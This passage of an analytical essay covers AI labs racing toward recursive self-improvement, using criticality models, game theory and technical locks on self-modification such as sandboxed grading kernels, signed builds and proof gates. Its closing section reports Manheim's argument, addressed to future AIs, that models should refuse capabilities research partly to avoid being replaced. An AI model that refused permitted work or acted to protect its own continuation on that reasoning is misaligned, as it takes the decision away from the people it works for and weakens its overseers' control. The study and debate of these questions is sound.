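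### Gains within and between labs

Whether a lead lasts also depends on how much labs learn from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts with a single lab and a number much like the one above,

𝓡 = χa/σ.

Here *a* is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If the value calculated from these three terms is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, while below 1 its effects fade. A lab can have a high χ with people still involved if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

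Burtsev arranges the gains for several labs in a matrix. The entry K_ij is the boost lab i gets from an improvement at lab j, divided by how hard further progress is for lab i. Diagonal entries are each lab's gains from its own work, and the others are its gains from other labs' work. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, called its spectral radius, is the factor by which the whole network eventually multiplies an improvement each round, and the network takes off if this factor exceeds 1.

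Suppose that each of two labs has an own gain of 0.8 and receives a transfer of 0.3 from the other. Lab A makes an improvement worth 1. Treating development as a series of separate rounds, which simplifies Burtsev's continuous model, gives the following effects:

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
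| 3 | 0.728 | 0.603 | 1.331 | 0.125 |

The total grows by 10% a round, because the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, although neither lab would pass 1 alone. (The 0.8 and 0.3 must already include the division by difficulty. If they were raw gains and σ were 2, the eigenvalue would be only 0.55.)

Lab A's lead halves every round, because the matrix's other eigenvalue is own gain minus transfer, or 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For two identical labs, the network takes off when own gain plus transfer exceeds 1, but a lead grows only when own gain minus transfer exceeds 1. AI progress as a whole could therefore be self-reinforcing even while every lab's lead shrinks.

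If the labs hid more of their findings and the transfer fell to 0.1, the network's factor would drop to 0.9 and it would no longer take off, but a lead would shrink by only 30% a round. If own gains then rose to 1.2, the network would take off again and leads would grow by 10% a round. Now suppose that, in the original case, one lab stopped using its own AI for research, so that its own gain was zero, while the two labs still learned from each other as before. The network's factor, which is the largest eigenvalue, would fall from 1.1 to 0.9. One lab's restraint is enough to prevent the takeoff in this example, though it would usually matter less with many labs.

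A lead can grow only so fast, because a lab has to train and test an improved model before that model can help with research. Burtsev shows that with a delay of τ years, growth cannot exceed ln 𝓡 / τ a year, however much research the lab does. With his assumed delay of half a year, a lead would need at least 3.6 years to double if 𝓡 is 1.1, and at least six months if 𝓡 is 2. For the lead to grow faster than that, the lab has to shorten its development cycle.

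Burtsev proves the eigenvalue rule only for small changes around the current path and for transfers without delay. Crossing the threshold also does not show how far progress will go, because σ rises as researchers exhaust a given set of methods. This rise can push the system back below 1, but it does not erase a lead built up in the meantime.

Burtsev also simulates labs racing to AGI, meaning broad competence across important tasks, and then to a much more capable superintelligence. When labs kept their gains mostly to themselves, the gap between them grew, and getting from AGI to superintelligence took 6.1 years. When they shared a lot, it took 2.8 years, even with 20% less research effort than in the closed case. Burtsev made up the inputs for illustration, so only the direction of the results is informative. Sharing helps followers keep up, but it can also make everyone faster.

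### How quickly open models catch up

No one has measured the transfer between frontier labs directly. The best substitute is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains a common way to calculate this lag, which is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model and count the time between their releases. This shows how much earlier a closed model reached that level, but not how far the open model is from today's best. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

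Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean that open models are catching up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its figures call for some caution. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from early December, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

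The lag is longer in some areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. An average lag of four months can therefore hide a longer one in an ability that matters.

These comparisons also leave out the models that labs keep to themselves. The Indian Express reports that one of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its assessment in early November. An open model four months behind Anthropic's public models could therefore be seven months or more behind the internal models that speed up the company's research. If the leader accelerates, a constant lag in months also means a growing gap in ability. Anthropic gained about 5 points on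 its index every four months at its old pace, compared with nearly 10 at the new pace.

Scores don't show how followers catch up, either. Followers may discover the same things independently, read the same papers, or use distillation (training a model on another model's answers). In late July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling models illicitly, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. A follower can distil only a model it can query, so if distillation explains much of the catching up, a lab could slow its rivals by keeping its best models internal.

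### Secrecy about methods

Labs share the results of their research more readily than their methods. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with a full account of the training data. A lab that downloads such a model gets its abilities but still has to work out how to make a better one. Openness may also be declining. @IT notes that Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, and that Moonshot AI tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3. It also reports that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety checks.

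Anthropic openly guards what makes its research faster. It told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks. The two-lab example supports his claim about risk, since less transfer makes a joint takeoff less likely. But less transfer also makes a leader's advantage last longer, so there is both a safety argument and a commercial one for secrecy.

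Anthropic's secrecy suggests that it believes its methods would work elsewhere and that its rivals don't yet have all of them. It cannot keep them secret forever, because staff move between companies and others may find the same ideas. How long they stay secret matters a great deal to a lab considering a pause, but there is no good public estimate.

### Compounding or catching up

People who expect leads to compound point to the pace inside Anthropic and the absence of an obvious obstacle. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolates the share of research that Claude leads and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Peter Wildeford, whom he also quotes, points out that labs can run their models with vastly more compute than the public can, so they would gain more from AI even if everyone had the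 same models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn a small gap in technical skill between firms into a large gap in power.

This is a serious possibility, but the extrapolations assume much of what they are meant to show. Todd's trend describes who does the research rather than how fast it advances, and METR is unsure whether a bottleneck lies ahead.

Sceptics doubt that AI is getting better at the parts of research that would keep the loop going. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent improvement to a training method that rewards answers a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics. He adds that sustained progress needs variety, but agents built from copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the earlier part of the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a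 problem in steps before they answer. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures as of April. A new kind of model can speed up progress at many labs even if none of them has a self-sustaining loop.

Salvaggio's argument is limited because a lab could build a lead in algorithms with AI that is good only at tasks whose results a program can check, as long as enough of the research consists of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The resulting lead would be worth less outside coding, mathematics and similar fields.

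At present the evidence favours the sceptics, who doubt that a lead would be permanent. The best available estimate puts the self-improvement loop at about half the necessary strength. If one lab had begun to improve faster than others could copy it, open models should also be falling further behind. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind in December, which is no longer than Epoch AI's average lags, though the two methods differ. The same check can't be done on the labs' unreleased models, where a growing lead would appear first.

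## Why labs keep racing when all would gain from slowing down

A lab can want the whole industry to slow down and still have good reason not to go first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a rival's promise to hold back doesn't change the lab's choice. In an assurance game, a lab does better by holding back if it can trust its rival to do the same, so a believable promise may be enough to persuade it.

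### Two games with different remedies

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the numbers below to illustrate the usual view of the AI race. The paper discusses states, but the numbers apply equally well to two labs. Each cell gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

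If lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Racing may be less rewarding than this, because a lead soon disappears or because a hasty lab can cause a disaster that ruins it along with everyone else. The payoffs might then look like this:

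| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B, so joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back earns A 3p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore hold back if p is more than one half. If being the only one to hold back were worse, with a payoff of −3 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 80% sure that B would hold back.

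Which table fits the labs depends mostly on how much a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back. The gain is large if a head start of a few months wins customers for good, and small if followers soon catch up. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that it is fairly small, though the labs' unreleased models could be further ahead. A lab that expects unchecked AI research to end badly for everyone also gains less by racing alone than a lab that considers the danger small. Two rivals may therefore fit different tables, with one willing to hold back if it could trust the other, and the other set on racing regardless.

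A lab's incentive to race also depends on how soon a rival would notice. Suppose the labs play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each responds to a rival's racing by racing for good. A lab that starts racing gains 1 for every month in which nobody notices (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 for every month after that (2 instead of 3). If the rival notices after three months, the lab ends up worse off in a contest that lasts three years (it gains 3 and loses 33) but better off in one that lasts five months (it gains 3 and loses 2). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the general point that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. It adds that very rapid progress makes the labs' situation more like a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make cooperation harder just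 when labs most need it.

### What makes a race more or less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Teams in the model choose how much care to take, and more care slows them down. A leader that is five months ahead can spend almost five months on extra testing and still finish first. With a one-month lead, it can spend less than one month. If the follower then drops some of its own tests, the leader has to drop more to stay ahead, which gives the follower a reason to drop more as well.

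Askell and colleagues report that the model implies a front-runner takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. Enmity makes things worse, because a team that can't bear to lose to a particular rival will give up more safety to win. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can also increase the danger, a less obvious result that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes too. A team that learns it is level with its rival knows how little caution it can take without falling behind. This result depends on teams choosing their level of care only once. Information is more useful to labs that can respond to what they see.

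Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, ask what would make a company willing to cooperate. Call A's payoffs *a* when both hold back, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does, and *d* when both race. A holds back if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each term gives one of their five conditions:

- **High trust:** p is high. A lab that cannot see how its rivals use their research agents has little basis for trust.
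- **Shared upside:** *a* is high. Labs might gain time for safety work and public confidence if all of them held back.
- **Low exposure:** *b* is not too bad. At METR's range of estimates, a lab that abstained for a year could fall anywhere from under four months to two years behind.
- **Low advantage:** *c* is low. This holds if rivals quickly copy whatever a racing lab discovers.
- **Shared downside:** *d* is low. The worse a joint race looks, the less a lab gives up by risking restraint.

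Other industries also reward speed, but drug companies don't generally compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize carelessness in those industries. These pressures are weaker in AI, since customers can't easily judge a model's safety, much of the harm falls on third parties, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. They are probably weaker still for self-modification, because customers never see the research agents that work inside a lab.

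The paper acknowledges gaps in its analysis. Being first may not be worth much, since in many markets later entrants have done better. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and firms can disagree about what counts as a breach. For example, two labs that promise to keep people in charge of AI research might sincerely disagree about whether using an agent to design, run and interpret an experiment breaks that promise.

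### A racing lab's price for a month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race over a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and self-improvement means that by the end of the period the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start.

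Each lab decides once how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Adding it up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

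Delay has two opposite effects on H. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but the world spends longer exposed to existing models. With Gan's inputs, the effect of the learning is larger. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, neither the labs nor a joint authority would want to slow down.

A racing lab slows only when one more month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least

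Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols and their values are:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- κ is how strongly the market rewards an early arrival, 0.075 a month. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the commercial winner alone, here one half. The labs keep the other half whoever wins.

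The threshold is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3% a month.

The formula compares what a lab gains and risks by arriving a month sooner. The lab gains r because the payoff comes earlier, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning improve, for a total of 2.75%. Since the lab runs only one of three frontiers, it adds a third as much hazard by hurrying as the industry adds when every lab hurries. Multiplying the lab's gain by three makes it comparable with the industry-wide hazard.

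The calculation changes under a common rule that binds every lab at once. All labs then arrive together, so none improves its odds, and the full hazard counts in the decision. Discounting is the only remaining reason not to delay, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25%. Starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe, racing labs refuse a month's delay unless it lowers that chance to about 73%. Under a common rule, lowering it to 74.94% would be enough to justify the delay.

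The results for the whole takeoff period differ accordingly:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
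| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a ban, since it cuts research to roughly an eight-hundredth of its racing level. Takeoff still takes only about four times as long, because the labs' compute keeps doubling while they wait. Governments might more plausibly adopt a rule with a delay of no more than a year, but that leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The common rule also serves only the labs' joint profits, leaving out what the public would gain from earlier AI or lose in a disaster.

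More labs make the race faster because each has more rivals to beat and bears a smaller share of the hazard it causes. The threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. These figures assume the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

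### One lab's restraint, more safety work and full publication

When one lab in the model slows down, it takes most of the loss itself and achieves little. The last column of the table below shows the restrained lab's prospects, calculated with Gan's formulas. Before it slows down, its chance of winning the prize is one in three.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its two rivals | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, same limit on all | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
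|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | about 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | about 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | about 19% |

In each row, limiting one lab reduces risk by 27% to 30% as much as limiting every lab would. The other labs slow down somewhat, because they have less to gain by hurrying once the restrained lab has almost no chance of winning. With other payoffs, a small act of restraint by one lab could make its rivals speed up. In the model, this happens with three labs if the prize is less than three times a lab's other value, and with four labs if it is less than eight times that value.

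Higher safety spending helps, but labs use part of the added safety to go faster. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most this budget allows. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety spending would lower it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race unchanged.

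Publishing everything would work much better in the model. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, all would share one frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each lab's research would raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion as it brought forward everyone's arrival. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without anyone forcing them.

This seems to contradict Burtsev's simulations, in which sharing made the whole industry faster, but the two models hold different things fixed. Burtsev fixes the amount of research and examines how far each discovery spreads. Gan lets labs choose how much research to do, but assumes that pooled research moves the frontier no faster than separate research at the same average level. Real publication would both reduce the reward for discoveries and let each one help more labs, and neither model shows which effect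 is larger. Gan also concedes that real releases come late, that labs would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

### How far to trust these figures

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% probability and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So does the judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the probability to 40%, which Gan uses to calculate how much safety researchers learn in a month. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chose κ to produce that share, so the 8.3% threshold would have to hold if labs raced that hard in this scenario. Nobody has measured how strongly the market rewards a month's head start.

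In several cases no value of κ makes a 50% research share a stable choice:

- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Racing then saves so much exposure to dangerous models that a month of delay is worth less.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Discounting and the shared hazard are then enough to push labs past 50%, even with no prize.
- A year's pause at the start would leave the probability above about 49%, which means that safety researchers learn too slowly.
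- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months, the model still predicts that labs race, at the maximum of 95%. But it does not explain a race at exactly the assumed speed.

The 11.8% limit matters because, as Gan notes, the median estimates of the probability of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, but they show how far the headline case is from ordinary expert opinion. With a starting probability of 25%, the threshold for racing labs drops to 1.7% a month and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

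The prize for speed also explains most of the race in the 75% case, but less than half in the 25% case. In the 75% case, abolishing the prize closes 91% of the gap if it is the first thing to change and 39% if labs already count all the hazard they cause, an average of 65%. In the 25% case, the average is 44%. These numbers are less reliable than the direction of the results, which is that labs that compete for a prize and share a danger go faster than they would choose to go together.

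### If labs can see and respond to each other

Labs in Gan's model choose their pace once, so they can't respond to each other's choices in the way that can sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster, which ends both firms' profits, can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits rise by α for each unit its own capability advances and fall by β for each unit its rival's advances. A firm is "pacing" when it keeps its capability level with safety.

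In the simplest version, the hazard λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety then face one of three situations:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but racing at all times is not.

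With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety.

The lower cut-off is also the point where joint pacing becomes more profitable than joint racing. So whenever both firms would gain by pacing forever, pacing is stable and they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle range, they play something like an assurance game, where each paces if it expects the other to. When the hazard is low, both firms make more money by racing, which harms only people whose interests the firms don't take into account.

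However, if safety is already far behind when the firms start, the leading firm prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Secrecy also weakens cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a rival sees a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. Between the cut-offs, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. With λ = 0.7, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, firms would have to discover a breach within about 0.2 units of time under their formula. That is about a seventh of the average wait for a disaster in a constant race, which would be 1.4 units. Anthropic kept an internal model unreleased for more than three months in 2026, long enough for a lab to gain a good deal before rivals could respond.

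In a third model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out would still face the danger from a rival's AGI. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Gan gets a similar result for a different reason, since each new lab in that model brings its own compute. Both results imply that mergers could reduce the danger, though they would also reduce competition.

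Fudenberg and Koh assume that labs respond to one another, which is more realistic than assuming that each lab chooses only once. They model only two firms, though, and assume that safety advances at the same rate however much the firms spend. Labs also see each other's releases much better than each other's research, so their situation is closer to the version of the model in which capabilities are hidden. If so, joint restraint is possible but fragile, and it depends as much on what labs can find out about each other as on what they want.

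### Does self-interest favour restraint?

The popular case for racing is that if one side doesn't build powerful AI, the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this argument. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, the case for a state to race rests on four claims: very powerful AI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who that is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that faster progress brings benefits such as new medicines sooner and gives safety researchers more capable models to study and use as assistants.

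Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a joint race is worse than its supporters think, and they lower its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table from 2 to 1. Even AI that does what its makers intend could be misused or provoke a war, and the laws and agreements that would prevent this take time. In reply to the point about safety research, they argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

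They also doubt that the winner would gain so much. A slightly better AI might not be enough to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind, and the rival could steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the revised table, racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back, and better against a rival that races (1 instead of 0), so a player that takes its rival's choice as given never does worse by racing. The argument therefore depends on the paper's further claim that restraint makes a rival more likely to hold back. If the rival holds back with probability 90% when A holds back and only 10% when A races, A averages 2.7 by holding back and 1.2 by racing. Dung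 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

Roussel and colleagues make the argument depend on how bad a loss of control would be. They assume that a country racing to superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and that a country which pauses runs none. Set the value of a safe win at 1. Let C be the cost of catastrophe, and W the winner's advantage, so that the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. In a simplified version with two equal rivals, where a lone racer always finishes first, the payoffs are

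both pause: 1 − W/2

race alone: 0.85 − 0.15C.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is better only if catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If W is 0.7, that threshold falls to 1.3. If W is below 0.3, pausing is better even if the racer would lose nothing but the prize in a catastrophe. The choice therefore depends as much on how long a lead lasts as on the danger.

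The full model has four possible outcomes. Both countries pause at one extreme and both race at the other, with a race most likely when they are almost level. In between, either both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could leave every country worse off, since even the winner might lose control of its AI. They want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and with others, and do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

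Fear of a rival can outweigh the danger even for players who take the danger seriously. Great uncertainty is normally a reason to delay an investment. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains why the United States and China are speeding up anyway. It treats AGI as a game of pre-emption, in which a player who waits may let someone else get there first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result for large markets has the same logic, and neither argument assumes that the players are ignorant or reckless.

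The case for restraint is also harder to make to companies than to countries. A government that cares about its citizens can count a catastrophe as far worse than losing a race. A company that cares only about profit can't lose more than everything it owns, so in the simplified calculation its C is close to zero unless it already has a valuable business to protect. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both assume that a disaster only ends the firms' profits, and labs in both may still race. Real labs have founders and staff who don't want to die in a catastrophe, which raises C, but they also have investors who may not share their estimate of the risk.

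Public statements do not show which game the labs are in. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several American AI companies backed Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down. But in both payoff tables, each lab prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so it would have reason to support slowing down in either game. Observers could tell the games apart only by seeing whether a lab held back when it had good evidence that its rivals were doing so.

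## Technical ways to make code hard to change, and who would adopt them

If labs cannot trust each other to hold back, they might try technical locks, which are measures that make a system's code or weights hard to change. Engineers already use several, mostly to keep agents from cheating on tests and outsiders from stealing models. Whether locks could also limit recursive self-improvement depends on what each one prevents, what drawbacks it has and who can remove it.

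### Withholding write access

The simplest way to make code hard to change is to restrict file permissions. An agent without write access to its scaffold, weights or training code can't change them, however good it is at programming.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own scaffold under a lock of this type. A separate program, the kernel, runs each agent in a fresh isolated environment, by default without a network connection, and scores the agent's work in a different environment. The scoring programs, hidden test data and passwords are never present where the agent runs, so the agent can't look up its grade or change how the kernel grades it. The kernel rejects any proposed edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file before scoring it. It also holds back any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain until a person has reviewed it.

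Only something a program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or an institution, can unconditionally protect the program's safety rules. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for programs that can rewrite their whole source. Any safety rule in the source is text that some sequence of workable edits can change. Adding a checker that vetoes bad edits doesn't help, because the checker is also in the source and an earlier edit can remove it. The proof shows that such a sequence of edits exists, not that a real system is likely to find it.

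*Countermind* (2025) proposes a finer division, in which the system could modify less critical parts of itself but its security rules would be read-only. A tamper-evident log would record every proposed change. The proposal would also bar changes to certain "layers" of the model's knowledge and values. It is hard to see how this would work in practice, since nobody knows how to identify the weights that hold a model's values.

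Withholding write access does little to slow an agent that only carries out tasks for customers. It is a much greater delay for an agent whose job is to improve the code, because each change has to wait for approval. Whoever administers the machines can remove the restriction. *Infinity Machine* has a setting for this. Normally, a new scoring method that an agent proposes stays inactive until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, it is approved automatically after three checks: a calibration on known cases, an audit for exploits, and a blind re-check of the final result. These checks may be good, but a lab in a hurry can remove human approval by switching modes.

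### Signed builds

A build is a version of a program that is ready to run. To sign one, a developer computes a short fingerprint of its files and uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Before running the program, the machine computes the fingerprint again and won't run it if the fingerprint doesn't match the signature. Phones check their operating systems this way. A lab could set up its chips to run only signed scaffolds, weights and training programs.

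Code signing stops an agent or an intruder from altering the software unnoticed. But research code changes many times a day, so a lab would have to sign constantly or exempt its experiments, which matter most for self-improvement. Whoever holds the secret key can approve anything, and a signature shows only that someone approved the files. If Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can read it, a signature may mean very little.

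An agent's behavior can change even when its scaffold and weights are fixed, because it still reads notes, instructions and documents that affect what it does. Requiring those to be signed as well would make the agent nearly useless.

### Code and weights that resist change

Developers can also make code hard to read, for example by removing meaningful names and tangling its structure. This slows the people who have to check the code as much as anyone who wants to modify it. That makes it a poor remedy, since the main worry about self-modification is that people can't keep up with the changes.

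A version for weights is more promising. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, discusses a method called Deep-Lock that might encrypt a model's weights so that only someone with the right key can modify the model. A developer could then publish a model while keeping control over who retrains it. *Beyond the Binary* calls for sustained research into whether this would work in practice, and points out that people still get even heavily protected closed models to ignore their safeguards.

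Making a model hard to retrain also makes its faults hard to correct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers guarantees that the United States could build into its AI to reassure other countries, notes that many people consider the ability to modify an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents. A method that makes good principles permanent could also do the same for bad ones. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a way to unlock the model for repairs, but they could also use it to improve the model.

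### Accepting a change only with a proof

The strictest method, which goes back to the Gödel machine, allows a system to change its code only with a proof that the new version is better. A lab could instead require a proof that the new version is safe.

Besides the difficulty of deriving real behaviour from axioms, an agent that acts only on proofs has a problem of self-trust. To approve a successor that also acts only on proofs, it must establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent must show that its own axioms are reliable, and Löb's theorem prevents this. By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this sentence for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. In the simplest designs, the agent can only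 trust successors that use weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the last. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a similar limit for machine learning. If the range of possible changes is unbounded, no gate can guarantee both reliability and continued progress in every case. Designers can recover such guarantees by restricting the range in advance, but this also rules out some improvements a lab would want.

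*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that, in practice, self-improving systems run tests when proofs are unavailable. Wu, Yin and colleagues make such tests stricter in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025). One part of their system proposes changes and another confirms them, subject to a limit on errors for the whole run.

Limiting the error rate of each test separately would be too weak. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole run, the lab must give each useless change only a 0.05% chance of passing. A standard test then needs about 2.8 times as many trials to detect a real improvement of a given size 80% of the time. A lab that won't run the extra trials will miss more real improvements, which is the trade-off Wu and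 colleagues describe.

Their certificate covers only the objective the lab chose to test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that passing a test is not enough if the agent can keep widening the set of programs it might become. With enough candidates and a fixed amount of data, some will fit the data by chance. The lab can undo this restriction by accepting weaker evidence, without changing any code.

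### Training models to refuse

A lab could also train its models to refuse to work on more capable AI. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, wants AI systems to refuse all AI research that isn't clearly for safety, and addresses much of his argument to future systems. He argues that a model that helps build its successor is helping the company replace it, and that the successor probably won't share its goals, because the companies that move fastest take the least care over this. Even a system that cared nothing for people would have reason to avoid an uncontrolled race, which could be almost as bad for AI systems as for humans. Manheim accepts that today's models have too little autonomy for this to sway them, but thinks that self-directed research will require enough awareness to understand the argument.

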